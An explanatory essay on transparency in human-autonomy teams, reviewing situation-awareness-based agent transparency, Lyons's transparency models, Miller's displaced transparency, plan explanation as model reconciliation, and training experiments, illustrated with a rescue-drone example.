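# Transparency before, during and after the task in human-autonomy teams

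## What does an operator need to know about an autonomous teammate?

A human-autonomy team is a group in which at least one person and at least one autonomous agent depend on each other to reach a shared goal. An autonomous agent is a machine that chooses some of its own actions within the task that people have set it. The person who works with the agent, called the operator, has to understand it well enough to know when to leave it alone and when to step in. Transparency is the information that lets the operator do this, and it covers the agent's goals, actions, reasoning, limits and likely next steps. Much of the research looks at transparency on a screen during the task, when the operator has the least attention to spare for it. One proposal is therefore to give the operator as little of this information as possible during the task, and the rest in training, a briefing beforehand and a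 review afterwards.

A mountain rescue operator in a vehicle on the valley floor might look for a missing hiker using a drone with a heat camera. The drone decides for itself where to search, when to drop lower for a closer look, and when to return for a fresh battery. At some point it hovers over one spot for four minutes. *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) describes nearly the same situation. If the operator knows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, she will expect it to hover, but if she believes it is returning to base, she will think something has gone wrong.

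### Tool or teammate

A remote-controlled drone with a camera would be a tool. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the difference between a tool and a teammate with a pilot who readily trusts her life to an autopilot but would recoil if an autonomous drone replaced her wingman on a dangerous mission. The autopilot performs one fixed function that she can easily verify, whereas she would have to give up control to the drone and trust it to help when she needs it. McNeese's more formal criteria for a human-autonomy team, in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, require two or more members who work interdependently toward a common goal, at least one of them an autonomous agent with its own role and a significant degree of agency.

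Lyons and his co-authors concede that the difference between automation and autonomy depends partly on the observer, because machines are deterministic and algorithmic. The difference still matters for transparency. An operator needs to know little more than how to set a machine if she can predict its actions precisely. When she cannot see what determines its next move, she also needs enough information to form a view of its goals and capabilities.

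### Mental models and common ground

The rescue operator forms a mental model of her drone, a working idea of how it behaves and why, which she uses to predict what it will do. Mental models are simplifications, and they can be useful even when they are wrong. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of this literature, repeats the psychologist Donald Norman's example of people who press a calculator's "clear" key many more times than they need to. The habit works, so nothing corrects the idea behind it. The operator's model might be that the drone starts where the hiker's phone last had a signal, works downhill, misses people under trees, and turns for home at thirty per cent battery. She can then work out roughly where it will be in ten minutes without looking at the tablet.

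Members of a team have a shared mental model when their models of the task and of each other agree closely enough for each member to predict the others. Converse, Cannon-Bowers and Salas proposed the idea in the early 1990s to study how teams should train. They distinguished four models per person (of the task, the equipment, the teammates, and the way the team interacts), which later work often combines into a task model and a team model. The idea has decent support in human teams. In a field study of 71 military combat teams, similarity of both the task models and the team models predicted performance. But as the team researcher Nancy Cooke put it, "all team members could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong". Agreement is enough for a convention, such as which side of a corridor to walk on, but a team that agrees on the wrong range for a heat camera will miss hikers.

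A further condition is common ground, which is what the members of a team know, and know that the others know, and so need not say. The idea comes from linguistics, where it describes how speakers present their understanding, check each other's, and agree on what to take for granted. Suppose the operator and a human colleague both heard at the morning briefing that the camera cannot see through tree cover, and each knows that the other heard it. When the colleague radios "gully four clear", the operator understands "clear, except under the trees". The proposal to spread transparency over time is meant to let machines leave shared knowledge unsaid too, but they are still some way from doing so. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues report in an overview that human-AI teams frequently underperform because of poor team cognition and inadequate mutual understanding.

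### Trust, and acting on it

Most of this field borrows its definition of trust from organisational psychology, as a willingness to accept vulnerability in the expectation of a good outcome. This attitude differs from reliance, which is the act of letting the agent decide or act. Trust and reliance usually rise and fall together, but not always. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues cite an experiment with a planner that proposed new routes for an uncrewed aircraft. When participants saw the planner's reasons, they complied with it twice as often, and an earlier correlation between their trust and their compliance disappeared. This may be because people who can judge a proposal on its merits have less need of a general feeling about its source.

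Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do in the conditions at hand. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, set out the ways in which a single decision can go. Applied to the drone, their scheme looks like this:

| The drone's report | What the operator does | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Proper use |
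| Right | Overrides it | Disuse, from distrust |
| Wrong | Overrides it and gets it right | Proper disuse |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse, from over-trust |
| Wrong | Overrides it and gets it wrong too | Error |

Misuse might occur after the drone has cleared six open slopes without a mistake. It then reports a wooded gully clear, and the operator crosses the gully off her map and sends the search party elsewhere, but the hiker is lying under the trees. For disuse, suppose that the drone spent the morning reporting sun-warmed boulders as possible casualties. In the evening, when the rocks have cooled and its detections are good, it reports a warm shape beside a stream, and the operator ignores it because of the earlier false alarms. In both cases she had formed a reasonable opinion of the drone from its record, but she did not know the conditions in which that record would hold.

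Chen and her co-authors therefore say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. An operator who learns that the camera fails under trees should trust it less there. They also label each correct decision in the scheme as calibrated trust, which is too generous. An operator who accepts everything will look perfectly calibrated as long as the drone is right, so judging calibration requires a series of cases that includes some failures.

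The last row of the table shows that the operator needs to know about the environment as well as the agent. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, attribute part of people's over-reliance to the fact that the machine gathers and interprets the information while the person sees only the recommendation, which leaves her with no judgment of her own to compare with it. In their experiment, online participants decided, with a computer's advice, whether to land a probe on Mars. In one phase the advice was always correct. In the other it was correct 60 per cent of the time and failed under a specific condition that the participants did not know about. Those who first saw the satellite positions, the dust storms and the entry angle made better judgments, both before and after the advice, and were better at telling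 where the computer went wrong, even though this information did not explain the computer's algorithm.

### Three levels: what, why and what next

The standard account of how people understand a situation is Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which she developed for settings such as air combat. Situation awareness has three levels, each dependent on the one before: perceiving the elements of the situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. In a search for a missing hiker, an operator might perceive a warm spot on the screen and fading light, comprehend that the spot may be the hiker and that there is an hour left to reach him, and project that the search party will arrive after dark. Situation awareness is temporary knowledge of one situation, while a mental model is stored in long-term memory and helps to produce that knowledge.

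Chen, Procci and colleagues turned Endsley's levels into requirements for what an agent should reveal about itself, and called the result Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT). At level 1, the operator learns what the agent is doing and what its goal is. The drone's message might read: "Searching gully 4 at 60 metres. Gully 5 next." Level 2 gives the reasoning behind the action and the constraints on it: "Gully 4 first because the phone last connected there. Ridge excluded because airspace is closed." Level 3 tells the operator what to expect and how uncertain it is: "Gully 4 finished in six minutes. One chance in three of missing a person under the trees."

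The second message reassures the operator and also lets her correct the drone. If she heard over the radio that the airspace had reopened at noon, she can tell the drone to drop that constraint. With only the first message, she would not know that an outdated rule was shaping the search.

The SAT levels need not build on one another as Endsley's do. Chen and her co-authors point out that an operator in a hurry may decide well enough with the proposed action (level 1) and the projected outcome (level 3), without the reasoning (level 2). The claim is useful for anyone who wants to shorten what an agent transmits during a task, but the early experiments barely test it because they mostly added the levels cumulatively, in order.

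*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) revised the model so that transparency runs in both directions. In the revised model, the person must also make her goals, reasoning and expectations available to the agent, and each must be clear about its own part of the shared work. An early step in this direction was a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Its display included the robot's interpretation of what the soldiers around it were doing, so that they could see when it was wrong.

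### Four models, and a second category

Lyons approached the same problem by dividing the information by subject into four models that a robot system should convey to a person. The intentional model covers what people built the robot for and the broad principles on which it deals with them, including whether it may ever override an order. The rescue operator would want to know beforehand if her drone will refuse to descend close to a casualty. The task model covers the robot's current goal, its progress, its errors and its capabilities in the present context. The analytic model covers how the robot reaches its decisions. Lyons's example is a robot that combines satellite images with ground sensors to locate an emergency. A person who knows this, and also knows that someone has compromised the sensors, can take over the navigation. The environment model covers what the robot detects about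 its surroundings, such as terrain, weather, threats and time pressure.

He adds a second category, robot-of-human transparency, which covers what the system conveys about its awareness of the person. It includes a teamwork model, which sets out who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the robot is currently using, and a model of the human's state, such as overload, fatigue or distress. A drone with such a model might display "You have not answered three alerts. Continuing the search without confirmation." The operator then knows that the drone has changed its behaviour because she has not answered.

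SAT sorts messages by what they help the operator understand, while Lyons sorts them by subject. A message about a gust of wind on the ridge always belongs to Lyons's environment model. In SAT, it is level 1 if it only gives the reading, level 2 if it explains a detour, and level 3 if it forecasts how long the drone can stay up. Lyons has no separate category for predictions. SAT focuses on current plans, so it has no natural place for facts that hold on every flight and that the operator could have learned weeks ago, such as that the drone will never descend close to a casualty.

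That last difference affects when people can receive the information. Chen and her co-authors define transparency as a quality of an interface, which ties it to the screen. Lyons writes of information that a person needs "before, during, or after interactions", and he names two opportunities to supply it, training and the interface. Purpose and method of analysis change slowly, so people can learn them in advance, but updates on the drone's progress through gully 4 are useful only while it is there.

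### The four phases

The proposal to spread transparency over time divides the life of a team into four phases. In training, the operator learns how the agent works, what it is for and where it fails. In the briefing before a mission, the operator and the agent's planning system settle the area, the plan and the division of work for that mission. During the task, the agent reports what could not be settled beforehand. In the review afterwards, the team goes over what it meant to do, what happened, why, and what to change. Training comes first, and the other three phases repeat with every mission. Christopher Miller calls transparency provided before or after the moment of action "displaced transparency".

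### Can a machine share a mental model?

Terms such as "shared mental model" come from the study of human teams, and researchers disagree about how well they apply to human-autonomy teams. An operator can plainly have a mental model of a drone, but it is less clear whether the drone can have a corresponding model, as a shared mental model would require.

The argument that people and machines can share a mental model starts from a definition by Jonker and colleagues. They argued in 2010 that two teammates share a mental model to the extent that they give the same answers to questions about the task and the team. This definition doesn't require a human mind, so a drone that can output its next waypoint counts as answering a question. Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams (2017), in *A Framework for developing and using shared mental models in human-agent teams*, worked out what an artificial agent would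 need to share a mental model with its teammates. Gervits, Thurston and colleagues, in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, then built such a system for several robots and tested it in a virtual task with human partners. They claimed the first empirical support for the benefits of shared mental models in human-agent teams.

According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, both projects wrongly treat a shared model as something one teammate possesses, whereas in the founding literature it arises between teammates when their knowledge overlaps. A robot may store a rich description of its operator, but somebody still has to compare that description with her actual mental model, and the framework includes no step for doing so. In the experiment, the robots shared a model with one another, but nobody elicited the human participants' models, and Gervits and colleagues left the human-robot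 case to future work. Their result is evidence that robots that coordinate in this way make better partners for a person, but it does not help settle the disputed question.

An agent built for one job also generally has no team model. The drone has a map, a routine for spotting heat and an estimate of its battery, but nothing in it represents the operator. (The review predates the spread of agents built on language models, which fit this description less well.) Much of a machine's behaviour is also fixed in advance, so the operator and the drone cannot adjust to each other as colleagues do. The operator has to learn the correct expectations about the drone, and their accuracy matters more than similarity between the teammates' models. No study up to 2022 had taken measurements from both the human and the artificial members of a team. Hanna and Richards found in 2018 that shared understanding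 with a virtual agent was associated with trust and performance, but they measured shared understanding only through participants' own ratings.

A shared mental model seems to imply aligned goals. However, the review essay *‘Human-AI Teaming’* highlights a remark in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) that the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear.

On a more modest reading, "shared mental model" means only that the person predicts the machine well and that the machine has a usable model of the person. This reading doesn't describe the machine in mental terms. The machine's model may be quite crude. For example, Scheutz and colleagues estimate a teammate's workload from heart rate, which is useful whether or not she has a matching idea in her own head. This is enough for most of the four-phase proposal, since training, briefings and reviews can all improve the operator's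 predictions without changing the drone's software.

Common ground is harder to establish on these terms because it depends on what each side knows about the other's knowledge. A drone with no record of who attended the briefing will either repeat the warning about trees at every wooded gully or omit it for a relief operator who never heard it. A stored list of who has learned what would probably be enough, and it is much simpler than a mind. Without such a list, a designer has to decide in advance what the drone may leave unsaid, and to whom.

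## Why not explain everything while the task is running?

Christopher Miller (2014) argued in *Delegation and transparency* that having the drone explain each decision as it makes it cannot work in most circumstances, because a person who keeps track of everything the automation does, and why, saves no mental effort by using it. If he is right, the team still needs a list of who learned what at the briefing. Miller later developed this argument into the case for displaced transparency.

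### The cost of an explanation

The rescue service gave the operator a drone that flies itself so that she could direct two search parties by radio. Reading each explanation uses some of the attention that the drone was supposed to free. If she follows all its decisions and the reasons for them, she may lose track of the search parties.

The timing makes this worse, because she most wants an explanation when the drone does something unexpected, and that tends to happen when a lot else is going on. Suppose the drone breaks off its search just as one party reports an injured member and the other reaches a stream it can't cross. She will at best half-read the explanation, and it may distract her from the injury. In some settings the message may arrive late or not at all. Miller gives the examples of military operations under radio jamming and spacecraft so distant that signals are delayed. In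 the mountains, a ridge between the drone and the vehicle could block the signal.

Miller's solution draws on how people manage human subordinates. A supervisor explains what she wants before the job starts and checks the result later. She set the goal herself, so she does not need a reminder of it during the work. Miller argues that operators could likewise receive much of the information on a transparency display at a quieter time, from years before the action to months after it.

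This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that explanations during the task add a lot to the operator's workload. Miller pointed out that experiments on transparency had rarely measured workload in overloaded periods, and had relied on coarse questionnaires when they measured it at all, so when he wrote, this effect was plausible but not proven. The second is that the operator will remember what she learned at the briefing and recognise when it applies, whereas a message on the screen would not rely on her memory in this way.

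### What can move, and what cannot

Miller thinks that Chen and her colleagues, by tying transparency to an interface, draw too much attention to the period when people are using one. He went through their SAT levels and argued that much of the content at every level could come earlier or later. Applied to the drone, his reasoning gives roughly this division:

| SAT level | Before the flight | During the flight | After the flight |
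|---|---|---|---|
| 1: what it is doing | Goal, search area, planned route | Current progress, departures from the plan | Where it actually went |
| 2: why | Priorities, standing constraints, rules for choosing | Reasons that the operator could not infer from the plan | The reasoning behind a surprising decision |
| 3: what to expect | Planned timings, known limits, past error rates | Changed timings and new risks | How the forecasts turned out |

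A plan that both sides know covers all three levels. If the operator and the drone have agreed that it will search gully 4 from 2:00 and gully 5 from 2:20, then at 2:10 the operator knows where the drone is, why it is there and where it will go next, without the drone sending a message. Miller makes the same point with a reconnaissance flight planned hour by hour.

All of this knowledge is wrong if the drone has left the plan, so its current state and deviations have to stay in the middle column. The messages can still be short. An operator who knows the route and the battery limit can work out from "Headwind on the ridge, turning back" that nobody will search gully 6 today. An operator who joined at noon would need the rest explained.

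Displacement helps less when the link fails completely, which is one of the cases Miller uses to argue for it. The operator then has a detailed picture of the flight but cannot tell whether it is still accurate. A plan can include rules for foreseeable problems, such as flying to a particular meadow if the link drops for five minutes. These rules make some deviations predictable, but the operator can only make a well-informed guess about the others.

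### Human teams that ask less

Miller uses human teams to show that teams can work with so little talk. High-performing human teams in dangerous work often communicate less than weaker ones, which he attributes to the understanding they built up in training and planning. He cites the work of Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty, who ran the Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training (TACT) experiment with colleagues at the research firm Alphatech in the early 1990s. The experiment was part of a research programme on decisions under stress that the US Navy supported after disasters such as the cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

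*Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (Serfaty, 1996) describes a study of sixty military officers who worked in teams of five. The hypothesis was that as workload rises, good teams shift from explicit coordination, in which people ask for what they need, to implicit coordination, in which teammates anticipate the need and supply the information unasked. Researchers measure this with an anticipation ratio, the information offered divided by the information requested.

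*The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) describes the procedure, in which each team ran the air defence of a simulated cruiser in the Arabian Gulf and sorted ambiguous aircraft into friendly, neutral and hostile. Each team played one low-stress and one high-stress scenario, went through one of three treatments, and then played two more scenarios. Control teams received no significant training. A second group learned to recognise signs of stress and adapt their coordination to it, watched videos of good and bad teamwork, and practised in two further scenarios. A third group had the same training, but their leader also gave a spoken assessment of the situation every three minutes, after which the other team members needed to report only what differed from it.

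Observers rated performance on a scale from 1 to 7. The control teams scored 3.56 before and 3.58 after. The trained teams rose from 3.56 to 4.28, and the trained teams with regular assessments rose from 4.69 to 5.52. Teamwork ratings followed a similar pattern. Differences this large between the groups would occur in only about one in a hundred such experiments if the training had made no difference.

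The result is weaker than that figure suggests. The analysis counts each of the twelve teams twice, once per stress level, as if they were separate teams. The group with regular assessments was already the best before training, and the two test sites had different observers, whose scores followed noticeably different patterns. Green also reports no extra practice for the control teams to match the two additional scenarios the others played. The experiment is reasonable evidence that some part of the training package helped, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from teammates anticipating each other's needs.

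The accounts also differ on whether the training helped most under stress, which is when it must work for Miller's argument to hold. Serfaty reports larger improvements under high stress and links them to a marked shift towards anticipation. In Green's data, teams with the basic training gained more in the low-stress scenarios, while those with regular assessments gained about equally under low and high stress. Green analysed only two of the experiment's five sets of measures, which might explain the discrepancy.

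The third group is the most interesting for a designer because its members received information during the task. The leader gave a short assessment every three minutes, in busy and quiet periods alike. The instruction in how to interpret and use these assessments moved to the training. This finding is weaker than evidence that teams can do without information during the task, but it is probably more useful. It also doesn't show whether the teams found the task easier. *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams* (Sperry, 1995) compared the better and worse performers in the same experiment and found that the superior teams reported higher workloads.

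A later theoretical article, *Building team effectiveness through adaptation*, argues that teams do best with mostly implicit coordination while they are acting and mostly explicit coordination in the transitions between periods of action, which fits Miller's division of time. It adds that when the task changes, the team's shared model may no longer fit the situation, and the team may have to change how much it coordinates explicitly. A team that has learned to say little therefore also has to recognise when it needs to say more.

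### Explanation as model reconciliation

Miller needed to explain how something an operator learned earlier could make a later message unnecessary. He found an account in automated planning, the branch of computer science that studies programs for working out sequences of actions. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Tathagata Chakraborti, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues criticised planners that explain a plan by reciting their own reasoning. They called this a soliloquy because it ignores what the listener already believes. On their view, a plan puzzles someone when it doesn't make sense in her own model, and a good explanation corrects the differences between her model and the planner's that cause the confusion.

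Let M_R be the robot's model, which contains what it takes to be true about the building, what it can do, and what each action costs. Let M_H be the operator's idea of that model. The robot has chosen a plan, π, that has the lowest cost of any plan in M_R. An explanation is then a set E of changes to M_H, each of which brings it into line with M_R, such that

cost of π in (M_H + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (M_H + E).

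An operator who has accepted the corrections in E would choose the same plan herself. Several sets of corrections may achieve this, and the robot should prefer the smallest.

Kambhampati's group had earlier used the example of an operator who sends a robot down a long corridor to fetch a medical kit from one of the side rooms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator believes rooms 2, 5 and 9 have kits, which would take 4, 6 and 10 minutes respectively to fetch. She expects the robot to go to room 2, but it drives past and heads for room 9.

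The robot has two facts that she lacks. Room 2 is locked, and collecting the key would add 8 minutes to the trip. The kit in room 5 is gone. The table shows the minutes for each trip under different corrections to her model.

| What the operator believes | Room 2 | Room 5 | Room 9 | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her original model, M_H | 4 | 6 | 10 | Room 2 |
| M_H + room 2 is locked | 12 | 6 | 10 | Room 5 |
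| M_H + the kit in room 5 is gone | 4 | none | 10 | Room 2 |
| M_H + both corrections | 12 | none | 10 | Room 9 |

Neither correction is enough alone, so the smallest explanation contains both. The robot's model may differ from hers in fifty other ways, such as the position of a trolley outside room 12, but the robot need not mention any of them.

A smallest explanation can fail when the operator learns another fact. Suppose a short cut through a storeroom would also save 5 minutes on the way to the key, but beds are blocking it. The operator knows neither fact, and they cancel out, so the robot mentions neither. Then a colleague tells her about the short cut. She now estimates that the trip to room 2 would take 7 minutes, so room 9 looks like a mistake again, although everything she has learned is true. Chakraborti and his co-authors therefore define a stricter explanation that no further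 fact from the robot's model can overturn. Here it would consist of the locked door, the missing kit and the blocked storeroom.

The definition doesn't specify when the operator has to receive the corrections. If she learned about the door and the missing kit at the start of her shift, the robot could drive to room 9 in silence without surprising her. But if the robot discovers the locked door only when it gets there, it has to tell her then.

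Moving an explanation from the task to the briefing tends to make it longer, a drawback Miller does not discuss. An explanation can be short when it has to justify one known plan. At a briefing, nobody knows which errands will come up during the day, so the corrections have to cover many possible plans. For example, the trolley outside room 12 matters if somebody later asks for a stretcher from room 13. How much longer the explanation gets will depend on how varied the work is.

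### Four untested predictions

Miller drew four predictions from this account. The first is that teammates whose models agree will need less time, effort and bandwidth to reach the same awareness of a situation. This is almost true by definition, since teammates with matching models have little to explain to each other.

The central prediction is that moving information to before or after the task will improve the operator's awareness and lower her workload, even when the link is poor or she is busy, provided that the reconciled models let her make sense of the information. A second, much bolder prediction is that reconciling models beforehand will help teammates draw correct inferences about each other in situations that nobody anticipated, with little or no communication. Memorising the route won't help a drone operator predict what the drone will do when it meets a paraglider, unless the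 briefing also taught her how it weighs a collision risk against an unfinished search. The last prediction is that reviews after the task will likewise help people predict what their teammate will do on later missions.

He had not tested any of them. He proposed the corridor with the medical kits as a suitable laboratory task because an experimenter could give the person a false belief about which room holds the kit, or give the robot one about where the person will be waiting. The closest thing to a result he could cite was an earlier analysis by Kambhampati's group in the same kind of setting, where a robot that modelled the person's likely reasoning made decisions that were 44 to 75 per cent better at avoiding conflicts over resources. But that robot was adjusting its own behaviour to the person, so the analysis does not test the prediction that a person will understand the robot better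 after an explanation at another time.

Miller also did not settle how much planning is worthwhile. Time spent on contingencies that never arise is partly wasted, and he expected the right amount of planning to vary with the context.

### Mismatches that nobody notices

Kambhampati observed that people generally neither offer nor ask for explanations while they believe their models agree, but that belief may be false. Suppose the drone reports a gully "clear" once it has scanned four-fifths of it, while the operator takes "clear" to mean that it has scanned the whole gully. The report arrives on time and matches the plan, so she has no reason to ask about it. If a team speaks only about deviations, its members can't tell from silence whether they agree or have both missed an error.

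Something similar may have happened on the Vincennes. Sperry recounts that an officer passed on reports of an aircraft descending and gaining speed, as an attacker would, although the read-out in front of him showed it climbing. Sperry puts this down to stress after recent skirmishes with Iranian gunboats. But people also have no reason to check a report that fits what they all expect. Miller allows that confirmations may be worth sending even when models agree, and cases like this suggest that some of them should contain enough detail to expose a mistake. A drone that added "80 per cent scanned" to "clear" would have revealed the misunderstanding.

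Shared planning can also make people agree too readily. Miller acknowledges this risk, mentioning groupthink and the gradual acceptance of unsafe practice as normal. Green worried that crews who heard their leader's assessment every few minutes would withhold contrary information, and recommended training them to speak up. An earlier experiment in the Navy programme gives this concern some support, and suggests that less talk is not always a sign of success. According to Sperry's summary, teams that heard their leader's current assessment did less explicit coordination, but they made more errors and reported no change in workload.

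A long shared history isn't always an advantage either. *Team coordination dynamics* describes an experiment in which intact teams and mixed teams whose members had not worked together for long faced unexpected obstacles. The mixed teams adapted better. The intact teams may have settled into habits that suited the old conditions. If so, repeated briefings and reviews with the same drone could have a similar effect on its operator.

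Model reconciliation is difficult in practice because a robot cannot look up the operator's beliefs, M_H. Chakraborti, Kambhampati and their colleagues demonstrated their method with simulated people, whose beliefs they wrote in the same symbolic language as the robot's. A real operator's beliefs are not written down this way. People infer each other's beliefs from words, tone and gestures, and still misunderstand each other often enough to cause accidents. If a robot guesses the operator's beliefs wrongly, the smallest explanation it calculates will leave out the correction she needs.

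One workaround is to give every operator the same briefing, check that she has understood it, and let the robot treat its contents as M_H. This makes the explanation longer than any single operator needs, but the robot doesn't have to infer what she believes. Her questions can then fill some of the gaps. If she asks "Why are you going to room 9 when there's a kit in room 5?", she reveals which of her beliefs is out of date, and the robot can answer in a few words. But she still has to notice the problem and find a moment to ask.

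## What should training teach about the agent?

A new drone operator learns the controls first. After an afternoon's practice, she can draw a search area on the tablet, set the altitude and call the drone home without knowing why it searches gully 4 before the ridge or what its camera misses. Psychologists who study human teams separate taskwork, the skills a job requires, from teamwork, the skills of doing it with others. In *There's no “I” in HAT*, Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues searched this literature for skills that people would also need with machines. They classed understanding the agent's capabilities as teamwork and listed it as a need in every human-autonomy team, however much the agent does alone.

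The operator can learn the agent's purpose, the rules it uses to make decisions, what it does better than she does, and the conditions in which it fails. She might learn this from a document, from practice with the agent, or from an instructor who deliberately shows her its failures. Few experiments compare these methods, and most took place in simulators and games.

### Reading about the agent or practising with it

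*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared a document with a practice round. The 60 participants came from a university, and nearly all played video games regularly. Each flew one aircraft in a surveillance game while a rule-based agent flew another. The pair had four minutes to identify targets on a map as neutral or hostile and find out what weapons the hostile ones had. Identifying a target was safe, but identifying a weapon meant flying into its range. The agent's aircraft withstood damage better than the participant's. The participant could let the agent choose its own priorities ("Auto" mode), set its priorities, or steer it from point to point.

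Twenty participants read a six-page document about how the agent planned its path and chose targets, and where it was stronger or weaker than a person. Bowers and colleagues based the document on model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with machine-learning models. Another twenty participants flew a practice round with the agent in which nothing was at stake. The remaining twenty learned little beyond how to give the agent commands. This last group and the readers practised flying without the agent. All three groups knew what the agent was for, so the experiment tested the value of knowing how it decides and what it is good at.

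Both the readers and the group that practised made use of the agent's strength sooner than the third group. They ordered it to identify weapons more often, especially in the first two of the four rounds. The third group worked this out later, so familiarisation saved about two rounds, or eight minutes of play. That is a small gain in a game, but a rescue team may not have two searches in which to learn who should do what.

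| | Read the document | Practised with the agent | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score per round | 1287 | 1295 | 1275 |
| Standard deviation | 140 | 253 | 236 |
| Quiz on the agent, out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |
| Correct on which target it prefers | 60% | 47% | 45% |
| Correct on whether it makes detours | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| Correct on which area it prefers | 45% | 47% | 30% |

The better division of labour barely affected the mean scores. The two familiarised groups did somewhat better on the quiz, but differences that large would appear in more than a third of such experiments if familiarisation had no effect. The quiz also had only three questions, so it was a coarse measure of knowledge.

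The last row of the table shows how little readers may remember of a document. They were asked whether the agent would favour a quarter of the map that held six more targets than the others. The correct answer was no, because the agent's rule required a lead of at least seven, and fewer than half of the readers got it right. Most participants thought the formulas behind such rules were too complex to use while playing, and eight readers said they needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. When Bowers and colleagues asked in interviews what had been worth knowing, 23 participants mentioned how the agent made its decisions, and 13 mentioned its strengths and weaknesses. An operator can probably make more use of "it goes for the nearest target" than of the exact threshold at which the agent changes its behaviour.

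### Why readers played safe and others experimented

The readers' caution came partly from the scoring. Identifying every target was worth about 600 points, and a participant who finished undamaged received another 700. A pair could score well above 1300 only by finishing early, which earned 15 points for each second left. To finish early, the pair also had to identify all the weapons, and the agent could not do this alone in the time available, so the participant had to risk her own aircraft too. The readers knew from the document that the agent could take more damage, so they tended to give it all the dangerous work and settle for about 1300.

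Bowers and colleagues regard this as fixation on one good strategy, which kept many readers from the highest scores. That is fair as a description of the game, but caution did not lower the readers' average score. Many participants who chased the speed bonus lost more to damage than they gained, and the readers had the best scores of any group in the final round. Their results also varied less, though the difference was not statistically reliable. A rescue service might well prefer cautious operators like these.

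The readers were also cautious in a less useful way, steering the agent directly more than the others did and using Auto mode less. Six people from the groups without a practice round with the agent said they did not understand Auto and would not risk trying it once points counted. The participants who had practised with the agent had already tried Auto when mistakes did not affect their score. Eight of them called it effective, compared with two in the other groups combined. Even an accurate written description of a mode can leave people unwilling to try it.

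People seem to look for such opportunities unprompted. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes users who tested an AI partner on moves where the right answer seemed obvious. The study recommends letting people run such tests when little is at stake, before they rely on the system. A drone operator could do this by asking a colleague to hide under a tree and sending the drone to find him.

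Practice had its own drawbacks. Participants who had flown with the agent beforehand reported more effort and frustration than the others. They mostly described what the agent did and understood less about how it worked. Such knowledge is useful until a situation arises that the practice round did not include. Bowers and colleagues therefore recommend combining documentation, structured practice and free exploration. The proposal is sensible, but none of their groups received all three.

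Some participants without a background in AI arrived with the mistaken belief that any machine-learning system keeps learning as people use it. Within the familiarised groups, participants with an AI background scored lower on the quiz than those without one (1.45 against 2.11), perhaps because they expected the agent to behave like systems they already knew. The groups were small and the pattern was weak, but it fits the idea of explanation as model reconciliation, in which the useful facts are those that correct a particular person's beliefs. An instructor could ask a few questions before training to find out which beliefs need correcting.

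### Showing people the agent's failures

A smooth practice round may lead the operator to overestimate the agent. One remedy is to make the agent fail in front of her. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) takes this idea furthest. It compares operators with people who handle working animals, and argues that they should take part while developers are still training the system. They would see the data, the mistakes and the fixes, and try to trick or break the system themselves. They would then know from experience where its limits lie and how it reaches them. But the argument is by analogy, without a trial, and someone who buys a finished drone has missed its training, although she can still try to break it when little is at stake.

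*The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, a dissertation from George Mason University, reports that people trusted the automation less when they experienced its failures during training. Lower trust helps prevent complacency, but it is an improvement only if people trusted the automation too much to begin with.

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested a mild form of failure exposure. Thirty teams of three each flew a simulated uncrewed aircraft and photographed targets on the ground. In each team, two participants served as navigator and photographer. They believed that the pilot was a computer program with limited language, but it was a member of the research team following a script in another room. This setup, called the Wizard of Oz method, allowed Johnson and colleagues to produce the same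 failures for every team, but it meant that no participant worked with an actual autonomous agent.

For each photograph, the navigator told the pilot about the target and the limits on speed and altitude, the pilot and photographer agreed on settings, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good enough. All the teams learned this routine and their controls from half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission, and the ten control teams received no other training.

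Ten other teams received coordination training. Their slides explained what information each teammate could see and encouraged the teams to pass on what mattered. In the practice mission, the pilot's script had it send or request information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60. Johnson and colleagues hoped that the humans would adopt this faster pace and keep it.

The last ten teams received trust-calibration training. Their slides described the agent as "still in development", prone to mistakes, and needing persistence from its teammates. When the pilot responded slowly during practice, a researcher told the participants to resend their message because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

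Each team then flew five 40-minute missions. The first went normally, and the others contained failures of two main kinds. In an automation failure, the equipment broke. For example, the photographer lost the flight data or all the screens went dark. In an autonomy failure, the pilot itself failed. It did not understand messages in one mission and applied the wrong speed and altitude in another. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack sent the aircraft towards an enemy position while the pilot reported that it was on course.

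Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with broken equipment and calibration training to help with a faulty pilot, but neither prediction held. The table compares each kind of training with the control training. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the training had no effect.

| Measure | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
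| Autonomy failures overcome | More (p = .024) | No improvement |
| Automation failures overcome | No improvement | No improvement |
| Anticipation ratio | Higher (p = .030) | No clear difference (p = .517) |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | Higher (p = .007) | No clear difference (p = .173) |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No clear difference (p = .164) | Higher (p = .002) |

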